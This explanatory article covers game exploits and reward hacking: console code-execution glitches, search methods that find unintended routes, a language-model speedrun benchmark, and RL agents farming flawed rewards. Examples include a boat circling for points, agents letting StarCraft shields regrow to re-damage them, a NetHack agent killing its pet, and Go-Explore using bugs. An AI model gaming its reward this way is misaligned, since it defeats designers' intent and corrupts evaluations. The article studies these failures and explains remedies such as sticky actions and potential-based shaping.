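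The players supply twelve instructions through the controllers, one per frame. Most only prepare addresses, and the last four change the game. The game counts worlds from zero, so it stores World 3 as 2 and World 8 as 7. The first three of those four instructions add 1, double the result and add 1 again, which takes 2 to 3, then 6, then 7. The fourth doubles the number stored for the game's mode, which changes it from normal play to the end of a castle, and the final ending appears.

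### Which hardware it needs, and whether it saves time

The method needs the Disk System version, which has the Minus World it requires and stores the program in writable memory, where a glitch can change the code. That version also keeps running after an interrupt that would crash the cartridge game. HotHardware's *New Super Mario Bros Ace Trick Discovered After 40 Years* also reports that the method works only on the Disk System and emulators, because the NES's memory is harder to rewrite and players can't finish the Minus World in the NES version.

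Even on the right hardware, the same inputs don't always work. The processor and the graphics chip can start up in any of four timing alignments, and in one of them the processor reads the wrong value. Other small timing differences can make the run fail. Many older consoles can't read the value at all. The players report at least three successful runs on Kosmic's console.

ACE doesn't save time in Super Mario Bros. The players state that their run is slower than the ordinary tool-assisted one, and Time Extension's *It's A Glitch That Makes Anything Possible* reports that the preparation takes longer than finishing the game normally. HotHardware gives a time of 5 minutes 15 seconds for the ACE route, about 30 seconds behind the human record by its account. The record is a little over 4 minutes 54 seconds, so the gap is closer to 20 seconds. The ACE time comes from that news report alone.

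In an earlier submission to TASVideos, OnehundredthCoin had already used ACE in the cartridge version of Super Mario Bros., although Kotaku reported that nobody had used it in the original game before. OnehundredthCoin wrote code into memory from inside Super Mario Bros. 3, then swapped the games without turning off the power. The code survived because Super Mario Bros. leaves a small region of memory uncleared when it starts. The 2026 method was therefore the first to need only Super Mario Bros.

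The swap run also shows that an exploit can depend on the emulator. It worked in the BizHawk emulator but crashed on a real console. At one point, the processor had to read the number 64 as its next instruction. BizHawk supplied 64, but the console halved it and supplied 32. OnehundredthCoin changed the starting value to 128, and the run then worked on the console.

### Total control in Super Mario World

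Skipping to the ending takes only a few instructions. To take full control of a game, players use their first instructions to write a small program that reads more instructions from the controllers. One such program, written by threecreepio for Super Mario Bros., stops the game, stores one byte per frame and then runs the stored bytes as code. At sixty frames a second, it can read 256 bytes in a little over four seconds.

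Players had been doing this for much longer in Super Mario World, a 1990 game for the Super Nintendo. TASVideos lists ACE runs of the game by a player called Masterjun from 2012 and 2014. Set Side B's *“Beating” Super Mario Bros By (Virtually) Swapping Cartridges* describes a run at a 2014 speedrunning event in which a device that plays back prepared inputs wrote the game Pong into memory and started it.

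*SNES Super Mario World "arbitrary code execution showcase" in 2:42:26.049* (IgorOliveira66X, 2026), a much longer demonstration, explains how such code keeps running. After using Masterjun's method to run controller inputs as instructions, IgorOliveira66X looked for a routine the game runs every frame. One such routine moves unused characters off the screen. It ends with a "return" instruction, followed by about 500 bytes of unused memory. Removing the "return" makes the processor continue into that memory, so any code there also runs every frame.

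IgorOliveira66X filled 335 of those bytes with a program that let the second controller change the game. One button let Mario jump in mid-air, another changed his power-up, and others changed the music or cancelled his death. Later in the run, a new main loop replaced the game's own. Controllers three and four could then supply more code while the first controller moved Mario and the second triggered effects. IgorOliveira66X changed the graphics, text and cutscenes while the game was running.

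### Weird machines

*Weird Machines, Exploitability, and Provable Unexploitability* (2017), by the security researcher Thomas Dullien, gives a general account of exploits like these. The term "weird machine" comes from earlier work by Sergey Bratus and others. In Dullien's account, a programmer imagines a small machine with a set of intended states and rules for moving between them. The program makes a real computer behave like this machine, but the computer has far more states. For example, the 2,048 bytes of working memory in a Famicom can hold 256²⁰⁴⁸ different combinations of values, a number with 4,933 digits.

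Some of a computer's states correspond to states the program is intended to have, and others occur briefly while the computer moves between those. Dullien calls the rest weird states. If a fault puts the computer in a weird state, the program keeps running and changes that state in ways nobody planned. These changes act as the instructions of a new machine, called a weird machine, and the attacker's inputs are its program. To exploit a fault, an attacker chooses a suitable intended state, moves the computer from there into a weird state, and then programs the weird machine.

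This account describes the Mario exploits well. A player state of 132 has no meaning in Nintendo's design, but the code still acts on it. Each odd fact the players collected, such as the effect of playing as Luigi, gave them another step to use. The account also treats the Minus World and ACE as differing in degree. Entering a pipe with a 1 in the warp variable already puts the game in a weird state, but it gives the player only a few new destinations. The 2026 method reaches states in which the player can write any program that fits.

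The same fault can be harmless in one program and serious in another. Dullien compares two versions of a small program that keeps secrets behind passwords. An attacker who can flip a single bit of memory can steal secrets from one version, but has almost no chance with the other, which stores its data differently. Likewise, the effect of the faulty slot search in the Mario games depends on which byte happens to contain zero.

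Some geometry exploits fit the idea too. When Mario goes far outside a level in Super Mario 64, the code keeps looking for floors using numbers it was not designed to handle, and players use the results to plan long routes. A wall without a collider fits less well. Mario may end up somewhere the designers didn't intend, but all the numbers are ordinary and the game usually carries on as designed, so players have little to program. To call his position weird, we would also need to know what the designers intended, which is often unclear, as with the sequence breaks in Metroid Prime.

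Most scoring exploits happen entirely within the game as designed. When an agent drives a boat in circles for points, every position, move and point is part of the design. The design rewards the wrong thing, so a computer that implemented it perfectly would still reward the circling. Removing every weird state (one outside the design) from a game would therefore prevent arbitrary code execution (ACE) but wouldn't fix a badly chosen score.

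### Whether agents have found such routes

People found all of these memory exploits, so none of them shows that an AI agent has found a way to corrupt a game's memory through its controls alone. An agent did find a score bug in the Atari game Q\*bert, but the researchers didn't establish its cause, so it doesn't demonstrate memory corruption. IgorOliveira66X credits ChatGPT with help, but the way into the game's memory came from Masterjun, and ChatGPT wasn't playing the game.

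The human cases are also a poor guide to what an agent could do with only a screen and a controller. The players had the game's code in readable form, and they could inspect its memory and restore a saved moment to try each of 256 values. Most of their progress would have earned an agent no reward, since the score doesn't rise when the program overwrites an unused byte. Luigi's Sidekick hit the original fault by accident, and an agent might do the same, but turning a crash into a repeatable exploit takes much more work.

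Convincing evidence would include a record of the agent's inputs and the memory they changed, and repeated runs in which the agent gained something from the change. Researchers would also have to rule out an emulator error like the one in OnehundredthCoin's cartridge swap, preferably by replaying the inputs on a real console.

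## How replay and search find unintended routes

The players who worked out the Mario exploits could return to a saved moment as often as they liked and try a different input each time. They could do this because most old console games are deterministic, meaning the same inputs from the same starting state always produce the same run. Programs can use this to search for fast or high-scoring routes, and some of these searches have found glitches. Determinism also makes games weaker tests, because an agent can score well by repeating a memorised sequence of button presses.

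### Same start, same inputs, same run

On each frame, a console computes its next state from its current state (the contents of its memory and chips) and the buttons the player is holding, with no element of chance. A starting state and a list of inputs therefore determine the whole run. Even events that look random, such as which way an enemy turns, usually come from a calculation on the frame count or earlier inputs. They happen the same way in a replay, though waiting one frame may change them.

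A recording of controller inputs is very small, as Murphy (2013) explains in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*. The NES reads its controllers once per frame, and each reading takes one byte, so a five-minute run for one player takes about 18,000 bytes. An emulator can replay those bytes at any speed. Replay is less reliable on a real console because its memory holds arbitrary values when the power comes on, while emulators usually fill memory with a fixed pattern.

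A controller's eight buttons give 256 combinations, so there are 256ⁿ ways to play the next n frames. Ten frames last a sixth of a second and allow about 10²⁴ input sequences. No search can try them all, so search methods differ mainly in which inputs they try and which results they keep.

### How people search with an emulator

Players who build tool-assisted speedruns (TAS) rely on save states, frame advance and re-recording. A save state is a copy of the emulated console's entire state, which the player can restore later. Frame advance stops the game after every frame, so the player can choose the next input without time pressure. Re-recording means going back to a save state and recording new inputs over the old ones, so the finished run contains only the attempts that worked.

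Save states make this search much faster. Suppose a clip near the end of a five-minute game needs three button presses, each on one of ten possible frames. That gives 1,000 combinations. Murphy's emulator took about 0.0005 seconds to calculate a frame, so testing every combination from the start of the game would take 18 million frames, or 2.5 hours. From a save state one second before the clip, it would take 60,000 frames, or 30 seconds.

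The finished run consists only of controller inputs, so it shows what the game's code allows, though the inputs are often too precise for a person to perform. People also decide what to pursue. A player may give up several seconds to set up a glitch, or study one wall for weeks because its edge looks wrong. A program needs a score to select which attempts to keep, and it may discard the first steps of a glitch if they don't raise that score.

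### High scores without looking at the screen

The Arcade Learning Environment originally started every Atari game in the same state and carried out the agent's actions exactly, so the same sequence of actions always gave the same result. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues tested an algorithm called the Brute, which exploits this. The Brute keeps a tree of the action sequences it has tried and the rewards they produced, and it needs to try each sequence only once. It replays the best sequence so far, with an occasional random action to look for a better one, and does not need to interpret what is on the screen.

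After 50 million frames of training, the Brute averaged 6,909 points in Asterix. DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm that plays from the pixels, averaged 3,501. The Brute did worse than DQN in three of the five games in this test. In an earlier comparison under different rules, however, it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

Machado and colleagues added sticky actions to separate memorised runs from play that responds to the game. On each frame, the environment repeats the previous action with probability 0.25 and otherwise carries out the new one. If the agent keeps choosing the new action, the delay lasts exactly k frames with probability 0.25ᵏ × 0.75. The paper's printed formula swaps the two probabilities. The average delay is a third of a frame, and an agent that watches the screen can correct for it.

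A memorised list of actions can't adjust when the game repeats the previous action. The repeat makes no difference if the next action on the list is the same, so only changes of action matter. A list with 20 changes runs exactly as written with probability 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent. With 100 changes, the probability is about 3 in 10 trillion. A late press doesn't always ruin a run, so the list may still score some points, but the Brute's results fell sharply.

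| Game | Brute | Brute with sticky actions | DQN | DQN with sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Other remedies have larger drawbacks than sticky actions. Many researchers began each game with a random number of idle frames, but everything after that is still deterministic, and in Freeway the idle frames have no effect. Another method replaces some actions with random ones. In Q\*bert, where the character hops around a pyramid of cubes, one random action near the edge can make it jump off and lose a life. With sticky actions, the agent can stop pressing the direction before the character lands near an edge, and the old action will probably have stopped repeating by then.

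*Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning experiments, turned on sticky actions by default, with a 0.25 chance at each step that the game repeats the agent's previous action. Sticky actions usually lowered scores but did not change which of the two algorithms tested was stronger. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) used the same probability in all its experiments.

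Sticky actions also make precise glitches harder to use. A trick that needs one change of input on an exact frame works in 75 per cent of attempts, one that needs five works in about 24 per cent, and one that needs 20 almost never works. An agent that can retry easily can therefore still learn tricks that need only a few exactly timed inputs.

### Playing out possible futures

Murphy wanted a program that could play NES games without any knowledge of the particular game. His first program, learnfun, analyses a short recording of a person playing. It looks for numbers in the console's memory that tend to rise, because progress usually raises some value, such as the score or Mario's position.

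A single number can be a poor measure of progress. When Mario moves from level 1-4 to 2-1, he has advanced, but the level number drops from 4 to 1. learnfun therefore compares several bytes in order, the way words are alphabetized letter by letter. It might compare the world numbers first, and the level numbers only if the worlds are equal. It builds many such orderings and gives the most weight to those whose values rose most between the start and end of the recording.

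A second program, playfun, chooses the inputs ten frames at a time. It keeps 40 possible futures, each an input sequence of 50 to 800 frames built mostly from ten-frame pieces of the human recording. To judge a ten-frame step, it restores the current state, plays the step, plays out each future from there and checks which orderings rose. It then commits to the step with the best prospects, drops the worst futures and adds new ones. It can make 1,600 test runs for each sixth of a second of play. A high-end desktop computer took about an hour to produce 16 seconds of play.

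playfun finished the first level of Super Mario Bros. every time, but the second held it up for a long while. Mario would jump onto a ledge to collect four coins and stay there until the time ran out, because climbing down brought no immediate gain. Murphy spent about six weekends on this and added a routine that went back and tried to improve earlier inputs, which didn't help. The solution was to correct an error in the weights of the orderings. Mario then collected the coins, jumped down and finished the level. The search had been thorough enough all along, but it was using a poor measure of progress.

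The program also used a glitch that let Mario stomp an enemy from below. Mario bounced off one Goomba and up into the feet of another, which would normally hurt him. But the game counts contact as a stomp whenever Mario is moving downwards, even if the enemy is above him, and he had just passed the top of his jump. The extra bounce carried him to a platform he couldn't otherwise have reached. Murphy doesn't claim to have been the first to notice the glitch.

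In Tetris, where the player loses when the falling pieces pile up to the top, playfun paused the game just before it would have lost and left it paused. Pausing is an ordinary function of the game, not a glitch. It worked because playfun's orderings measured whether numbers in memory went up or down, and pausing kept those measurements from getting worse.

### Evolution finds a score bug in Q\*bert

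playfun needs the emulator for every decision, since it produces a list of inputs and not a policy. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, searched for policies instead. They used an evolution strategy, a method from the 1970s that changes a policy at random and keeps what scores well.

Their policy was a neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers, written together as θ. In each round, the algorithm made 798 copies of the network, added random noise to each and let each copy play one game. It then ranked the copies by score and moved θ towards the best 50:

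θ′ = θ + σ(w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀).

Here εⱼ is the noise in the copy that ranked j-th, σ sets the size of the noise, and wⱼ is a weight that falls with rank. The best copy gets about 8 per cent of the total weight, no matter how far its score exceeds the others. One lucky game therefore has limited influence on the search, and a trick lasts only if slightly altered networks that use it keep ranking highly. But each copy plays only one game per round, so a trick that works some of the time can still spread.

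In one Q\*bert solution, the agent finished the first level and then jumped from cube to cube, seemingly at random. For reasons Chrabaszcz and colleagues couldn't explain, the game stayed on the first level, the cubes started to blink, and the score rose to nearly a million before the episode's time limit.

The trick was unreliable. The network played 30 test games, each starting with up to 30 idle actions, and scored low in 22 of them. If the other eight each scored nearly a million, the average would be roughly 260,000, close to the 263,242 reported for the best training run. Almost none of the games would have scored near that average. The other two training runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

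Another solution used no apparent bug. The agent lured an enemy to the edge of the pyramid and jumped off, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but the points for the enemy were enough to earn it back, so the agent repeated the cycle.

The score bug may not have been new. Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't say whether players already knew of it. About five months earlier, Machado and colleagues had mentioned a Q\*bert bug that agents could exploit with perfectly timed actions. They had heard about it from the researcher Ziyu Wang and don't describe it further, so it may or may not be the same bug. The evolution strategy had no information about either bug.

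### Returning to places already reached

In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game about exploring underground rooms, the player must cross several hazards before earning any points. Random play almost never gets that far, so ordinary reinforcement learning has few rewards to learn from.

*Go-Explore* (2019) describes an algorithm that keeps an archive of the places it has reached in a game. It shrinks each screen to a small, coarse picture and treats screens with the same picture as one place. For each place, it stores a way to get back, usually a save state. It then repeatedly picks a place from the archive, returns to it, tries random actions from there and adds any new places or better routes. This lets it return to a promising room even after a thousand failed attempts to leave it.

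The best routes found this way are lists of inputs, so they share the weakness of the Brute's. A second phase therefore trains a policy with reinforcement learning. The agent starts near the end of a recorded route and practises until it can do about as well as the recording. The starting point then moves further back, until the agent can play the whole route under sticky actions.

Go-Explore also triggered a little-known bug called the treasure room curse. Each level ends in a treasure room, and once the bug is triggered, gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing there. In 51 of the 57 runs that solved the first level, the highest-scoring route used the bug. Players already knew about it, but Go-Explore found it without being told where to look. The researchers removed such routes before training policies.

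The version of Go-Explore that had no knowledge of the particular game eventually averaged 43,791 points. *First return, then explore* (2020), a later paper on the method, reports that Go-Explore can score well above the human record of 1.2 million. To reach such scores, the researchers had to fix a fault in the environment. The game's score rolls over at 1 million, and the Arcade Learning Environment treated this as a loss of a million points. An agent trained on this reward would have learned to stop just short of the rollover.

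The Go-Explore researchers also found that the environment didn't let the agent move on to the next level on its last life, though the original game allows this. One version of Go-Explore often reached the treasure room on its last life, because it had learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return quickly to a room's entrance. The researchers ended its episodes at the first death, which avoided the fault and stopped the agent from using deaths as a shortcut.

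### An undocumented loop in Montezuma's Revenge

A search can also find a glitch that nobody has described. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) reports one in the same game. Its method runs many copies of the game side by side, in four groups, and keeps no archive of coarse pictures. Each copy picks a random action and mostly holds it for a short stretch. The algorithm then picks the copy with the highest score, breaking ties by how unfamiliar the screen is to a neural network trained on earlier screens. Copies that have lost a life restart from that copy's state, and from time to time a whole group does. If every copy in a group dies, they all go back to earlier states.

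When Mhammedi and Cohan chose randomly among the surviving copies instead of using the measure of unfamiliarity, the search didn't complete the first level. With the measure, 100 searches of up to 400 million frames each found routes worth 98,249 points on average. Policies trained from these routes averaged 196,312 points, compared with 43,791 for the equivalent version of Go-Explore.

The glitch is in the middle room of each level, which contains a torch and a rolling skull. If the agent carries a key, jumps left from the rope on the right and hits the skull's platform, the key disappears and the agent receives points. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the agent can fetch it and repeat this forever. Mhammedi and Cohan describe the bug as previously undocumented, which is hard to verify for a game that people have played since the 1980s. They give a sequence of frames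 and clearly explain the cause and effect, so others can check that the bug exists.

The loop was found with sticky actions on, so it can't depend on a long series of exactly timed inputs. The agent also scores points as soon as it hits the platform, so a search that favours higher scores keeps the attempt immediately.

To stop the search from looping, the researchers added a check that ran whenever the agent earned points. If the screen matched the middle room and the last four frames showed a burst of movement near the rope, the program treated that copy as dead. They also discarded any test game with 30 or more consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000 points, which indicated the treasure room curse.

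They allowed another odd strategy, in which some of the best policies waited near the first room for its key to reappear instead of crossing the level to find others. Mhammedi and Cohan call this a feature, since some levels can't be finished without using that key several times. The 196,312 therefore includes some play the game's designers may not have expected, but neither of the two endless loops.

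### SpeedrunBench

None of these searches used a language model. *SPEEDRUNBENCH*, a 2026 preprint by Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues from the AI evaluation company Patronus AI and the University of Washington, tests whether language models can make a run faster. The benchmark has ten games, including Super Mario Bros., Pokémon, Mario Kart 64, Civilization and open-source games that resemble some of them. It uses the same harness for every model and counts the frames needed to reach a goal.

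Each game has three settings. In the online setting, the model sees the screen and plays live. In the other two, it works more like a TAS player and sees no images. It submits a complete list of inputs, and a program runs them and returns either the frame on which the run reached the goal or a notice that it failed. The model usually has 200 turns to improve the list. In the seeded setting, it starts from a working run, while in the scratch setting it builds one from nothing.

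Playing Pokémon Blue live, three models earned the first badge.

| Player | Frames to the first badge | Compared with the record |
|---|---|---|
| Human record | about 40,435 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 4.0 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 7.0 times |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 11.8 times |

A test that checked only whether the model earned the badge would give all three the same score. The human figure comes from a run under rules that forbid glitches, so the gap must come from ordinary play. Even Opus 5 lost all its Pokémon twice on the way, and the game sent it back each time.

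Fujinuma and colleagues then gave Opus 5's run to other models to improve. Kimi K3 improved it the most, by 24.4 per cent, which would shorten it to about 121,000 frames. Much of the improvement came from avoiding one of the two defeats.

#### Why a working run can hold a model back

Eleven models tried the first level of SuperTux, an open-source game similar to Super Mario Bros., in both the seeded and scratch settings. The seed was a 9,498-frame run that GPT-5.6 Sol had played live. Eight of the models finished the level from scratch, and all eight did far better from scratch than in the seeded setting.

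| Model | Frames from the seed | Frames from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9,428 | 1,844 |
| GLM 5.3 | 8,412 | 1,845 |
| GLM 5.2 | 8,887 | 2,405 |

The best result from any model seeded with a working run was 8,412 frames, while the worst successful result from scratch was 2,405. Fujinuma and colleagues conclude that seeded models make small changes around the working run and keep its slow route. That fits how an input list works, because removing one early frame makes every later input happen a frame sooner, and a jump that used to clear an enemy may now hit it. Small changes late in the run are safer, but they can't fix a bad route.

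The seed still helped the weakest models. Gemini 3.7 Flash, Inkling and Inkling-Small never finished the level from scratch, so without a seed they had nothing to improve.

#### More attempts per turn

The researchers also let some models test many lists in each turn, though accounts differ on whether the limit was 200 or there was none. In SuperTux, a model given a slow human run then removed most of the run's failed lives. In the first level of Super Mario Land, GLM 5.2 came close to the human record of 37.6 seconds. Fujinuma and colleagues conclude that the number of attempts matters more than the choice of model. The larger budget clearly helped, but they report it for only a few models and two short levels, so their conclusion needs more support.

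The test on a fast run was much harder. GPT-5.6 Sol started with a tool-assisted run of the whole of Super Mario Bros., 18,834 frames long, and after 200 turns had saved three frames, or a twentieth of a second. The run dates from 2003 and players have since made faster ones, so it was not near the limit, but the model found almost none of the improvements that people had found. Merging two other fast runs produced a run 26 frames shorter than the faster of the two.

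#### Pokémon and its less famous counterpart

The researchers compared Pokémon with Tuxemon, an open-source game of the same type, to see how much models rely on what people have written about a game. In both games, each model started with a run that reached the first gym goal and had the same number of turns to reach it faster. The best improvement was 5.9 per cent in Tuxemon, by GLM 5.3, and 24.4 per cent in Pokémon, by Kimi K3. Four of the eleven models never produced a Tuxemon run that reached the gym, while every model produced at least one successful run in Pokémon.

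Fujinuma and colleagues take this as a sign that models know popular games from their training data. That is plausible, but the seeds also differed. The Pokémon seed contained two defeats, which gave models an obvious way to save thousands of frames. The Tuxemon seed was a scripted route of 105,400 frames that may have had much less waste. The change in ranking is somewhat better evidence, because Kimi K3 led in Pokémon but made no improvement in Tuxemon, while Inkling-Small rose from last in Pokémon to third in Tuxemon. Even so, a fair test would need seeds with similar mistakes.

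#### Better execution or new glitches

A player can shorten a run by wasting less time on a route the designers intended or by finding a way around part of the game. SpeedrunBench counts the frames saved the same way in both cases. Fujinuma and colleagues say their benchmark tests discovery, among other abilities, and give the new Super Mario Bros. code-execution glitch as an example of what human speedrunners discover. But they don't report that any model found a new glitch.

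The explained gains all come from better execution or planning, such as losing fewer battles, dying less often and avoiding a slow route. An unintended shortcut is most likely in the SuperTux runs from scratch, where the models had no route to copy and saved the most time. A low frame count can't show whether Tux ran past a wall or through it, so researchers would have to watch the replays and check each unusual movement against the game's code.

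## Scores and success checks that pay for the wrong thing

In games, the reward is usually the score, points for partial progress, or the result of a success check. Agents can often raise it without doing what the researchers wanted, even if the walls are solid and the physics is accurate.

### Why researchers pay for partial progress

Many goals, like a win in NetHack, are too distant for an agent to reach by accident. In Minecraft, a skilled player usually needs more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions, to make a diamond pickaxe. An agent that started from random play would learn nothing from a reward for the pickaxe alone. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), a paper from OpenAI, describes one that was rewarded for each useful item on the way to the pickaxe. It still earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably, which is normally the first step.

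Researchers therefore add shaping rewards, which are payments for steps that should lead towards the goal. These cause trouble when the agent can collect the same payment again and again. Suppose a game pays 20 points for finishing, which takes 50 steps, and 3 points for hitting a target that reappears every 10 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two plans are worth

finishing: 20 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 12

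circling: 3 × (0.99¹⁰ + 0.99²⁰ + …) = 3 × 0.99¹⁰ / (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 28.

The agent would prefer finishing only if the bonus for it exceeded about 47. Changing the discount factor doesn't help, because circling is worth at least 1.8 times as much as finishing whatever the factor is. A more patient agent values more of the later laps, and a less patient one gives less weight to the distant finish.

A time limit changes the best plan only slightly. If the episode ends after 1,000 steps and the agent doesn't discount future rewards, its best plan is to circle 95 times and then finish, which scores 305 points. An agent that can't tell how much time is left will probably keep circling.

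### The boat that never finished

CoastRunners, the boat-racing game, is the standard example. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, but people understand the aim is to finish ahead of the other boats. OpenAI included it in an internal benchmark of racing games and used the score as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean a good race.

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described the result in a 2016 blog post, which Dharna and colleagues quote. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Even so, it scored about 20 per cent more on average than human players, and more than was possible by completing the course normally.

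Krakovna and colleagues call the points for targets a shaping reward, but the points were already part of the game, not added by OpenAI. They do no harm when the player also wants to win. In the gridworld boat race described by Leike and colleagues, shuttling back and forth earned the same reward as driving laps. In CoastRunners, the trick earned more, so training favoured it.

Dharna and colleagues conclude that researchers can't judge a reward separately from the level in which the agent collects it. The same scoring might have produced an agent that raced if the targets had not reappeared or the course had lacked a lagoon. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* mentions smaller loops in Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist, where agents kept repeating a poor route for a small reward.

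### Damage that grows back

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, the team of agents earns rewards for hurting the enemy. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses the challenge as a test, lists the rewards as one point for each point of health the enemies lose, plus 10 for each kill and 200 for winning. *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lighter imitation of the environment, reports that lost shield points count too.

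The Protoss, one of StarCraft's races, have shields that recover if nobody attacks them for a while. Mikayel Samvelyan, who helped create the challenge, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to exploit this. When they could have killed a Protoss unit, they let its shield recover and then shot the shield down again.

The formula makes this attractive even with a large bonus for winning, because the agents can postpone the win without giving it up. A Stalker, a Protoss unit, has 80 points of health and 80 of shield, according to *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022). If a Stalker is the last enemy and has lost its shield, killing it earns 80 + 10 + 200 = 290 points. If the agents wait for the shield to recover and remove it again, they earn another 80 and can still make the kill afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.99, and assuming each set of points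 is awarded all at once, the extra round is worthwhile if it takes no more than 24 steps. The agents do have to survive the Stalker's fire in the meantime.

The developers patched the exploit, though Dharna and colleagues don't describe how. *SMAClite* notes that the original environment scales its rewards so that they should total at most 20 per episode, but that regeneration can push the total higher. A total above 20 therefore means the team has been rewarded more than once for removing some of the same health or shield points. A team could also exploit regeneration and stay below 20 by repeatedly damaging one enemy and ignoring the others.

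### One NetHack score, two bad strategies

A 2021 competition at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, ranked NetHack agents by the game's score. Many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there instead of heading for the amulet. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which introduced the software that lets AI agents play NetHack, had recommended the score for comparing methods but had already questioned whether it was enough to train an agent to win.

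People were probably responsible for some of the camping that Dharna and colleagues say the agents learned. The competition's own report, *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022), says that many teams chose strategies that raised the score at the expense of progress. Symbolic bots, which follow hand-written rules, had three times the median score of the agents trained with deep reinforcement learning. If a symbolic bot camps, its programmer has usually read the scoring rules and decided that it should.

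Training on the same score can also produce the opposite behaviour. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on the score alone, and it rushed down the dungeon to collect the points for new levels and the gold it found there, without first gaining the experience it needed to survive. It also killed its pet in 99.4 per cent of games. The pet accompanies the player from the start and helps in fights, but killing it earns points, and a living pet kills monsters that would have earned the agent points.

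The competition report suggested recording the milestones an agent reaches, as tournaments for players do. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), a paper on language agents that use skills written as code, still uses the change in score as the training reward. But it also reports progress towards winning separately, because the two can diverge. Reporting progress lets readers see when an agent is camping, but doesn't prevent it.

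### An agent that watched the flowers

Researchers can also reward novelty, hoping that an agent that looks for new places will eventually reach the goal. Peter Whidden tried this with an agent playing Pokémon Red. His program shrank each screen to a small picture and compared it with the pictures it had already stored. If x is the new picture, d measures how different two pictures are, and τ is a threshold, the agent earned a reward when

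d(x, m) > τ for every stored picture m.

The program then stored x as well, so the same screen couldn't pay twice.

This worked at first, and the agent quickly left the starting room and went outdoors. But then it stayed in one part of the first town, where the water and flowers were animated and people walked about. Each new combination of their positions could count as a new screen. For example, five independent animations with four positions each would give 4⁵ = 1,024 screens, which the agent could see without going to the next town.

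Whidden fixed this by raising the threshold so that the animations changed too little of the picture to count but a new place still changed enough. The agent then explored the rest of the map. A higher threshold could also hide small changes that matter, such as a gap where a tree used to block the path, so the right value depends on the game.

The flowers are an example of the "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent that seeks surprises gets stuck in front of a source of endless random images. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent that observed only whether flowers were present, not their exact shape and colour, wouldn't have had this problem. They add that it might still find another source of novelty in what it did observe.

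Klissarov and colleagues rewarded some of their agents for the text messages NetHack displays, but reduced the reward for repeats, so that the nth appearance of a message in an episode earned only 1/n³ of its full reward. Since 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … adds up to about 1.2, repeating one message for ever earns only about 20 per cent more than seeing it once. Without this reduction, the agents fell into endless loops, trying to use armour and weapons that their controls didn't let them use. Counting identical screens wouldn't have solved Whidden's problem, because each slightly different picture of the flowers would have counted as new.

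### Payments that no loop can farm

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to pay for partial progress without changing which behaviour is best. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which gives each state a number for how promising it is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Apart from the effect of discounting, the agent earns points when it moves to a better state and loses them when it moves back. Over T steps, the discounted extra rewards are

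[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens to every other term between the start and the end. The sum telescopes to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the run continues forever and the potential stays within fixed limits, the first term shrinks to zero. If the run ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. Either way, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every run from the same start therefore gets the same amount added to its value, so their ranking doesn't change.

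In the earlier example, suppose the designer replaces the points for targets with a potential, and that the state where the agent circles has a potential of 30. A lap takes 10 steps and ends where it began, so it pays (0.99¹⁰ − 1) × 30, a loss of about 2.9 points. Circling for ever is worth −30 in total. Finishing is worth 12 − 30 = −18, so the agent now does better to finish. (If the potential is negative, a lap pays a small positive amount, but the total still comes to −Φ(s₀), as it does for every other run.)

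The same method would stop shield farming. If Φ is the amount of health and shield that the enemies are missing, then, ignoring the discount, shooting down an 80-point shield earns 80 points and letting it recover loses 80, so the cycle adds nothing to the total. The original reward added points for the damage but subtracted none for the recovery. As Krakovna and colleagues note, shaping rewards that don't have this form can change the best policy.

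The agent gains no net reward from a potential over a whole run, but it gets earlier information about which steps help, which can make a distant goal much easier to learn.

The guarantee is also limited to preserving the ranking that the existing reward gives, even if that ranking is wrong. If OpenAI had kept the CoastRunners score and added a potential for progress along the course, circling would still have been the best strategy. Potential-based shaping also doesn't reduce the incentive to exploit a gap in a wall, and it can't correct a check that reports success when the agent has failed.

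It doesn't directly cover novelty rewards either, because these depend on what the agent has already seen, not just the current game state. Time limits can also cause problems. If the designer forgets to set the potential to zero when time runs out, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains, and the agent gains by being in a promising state then, whether or not it finishes the task.

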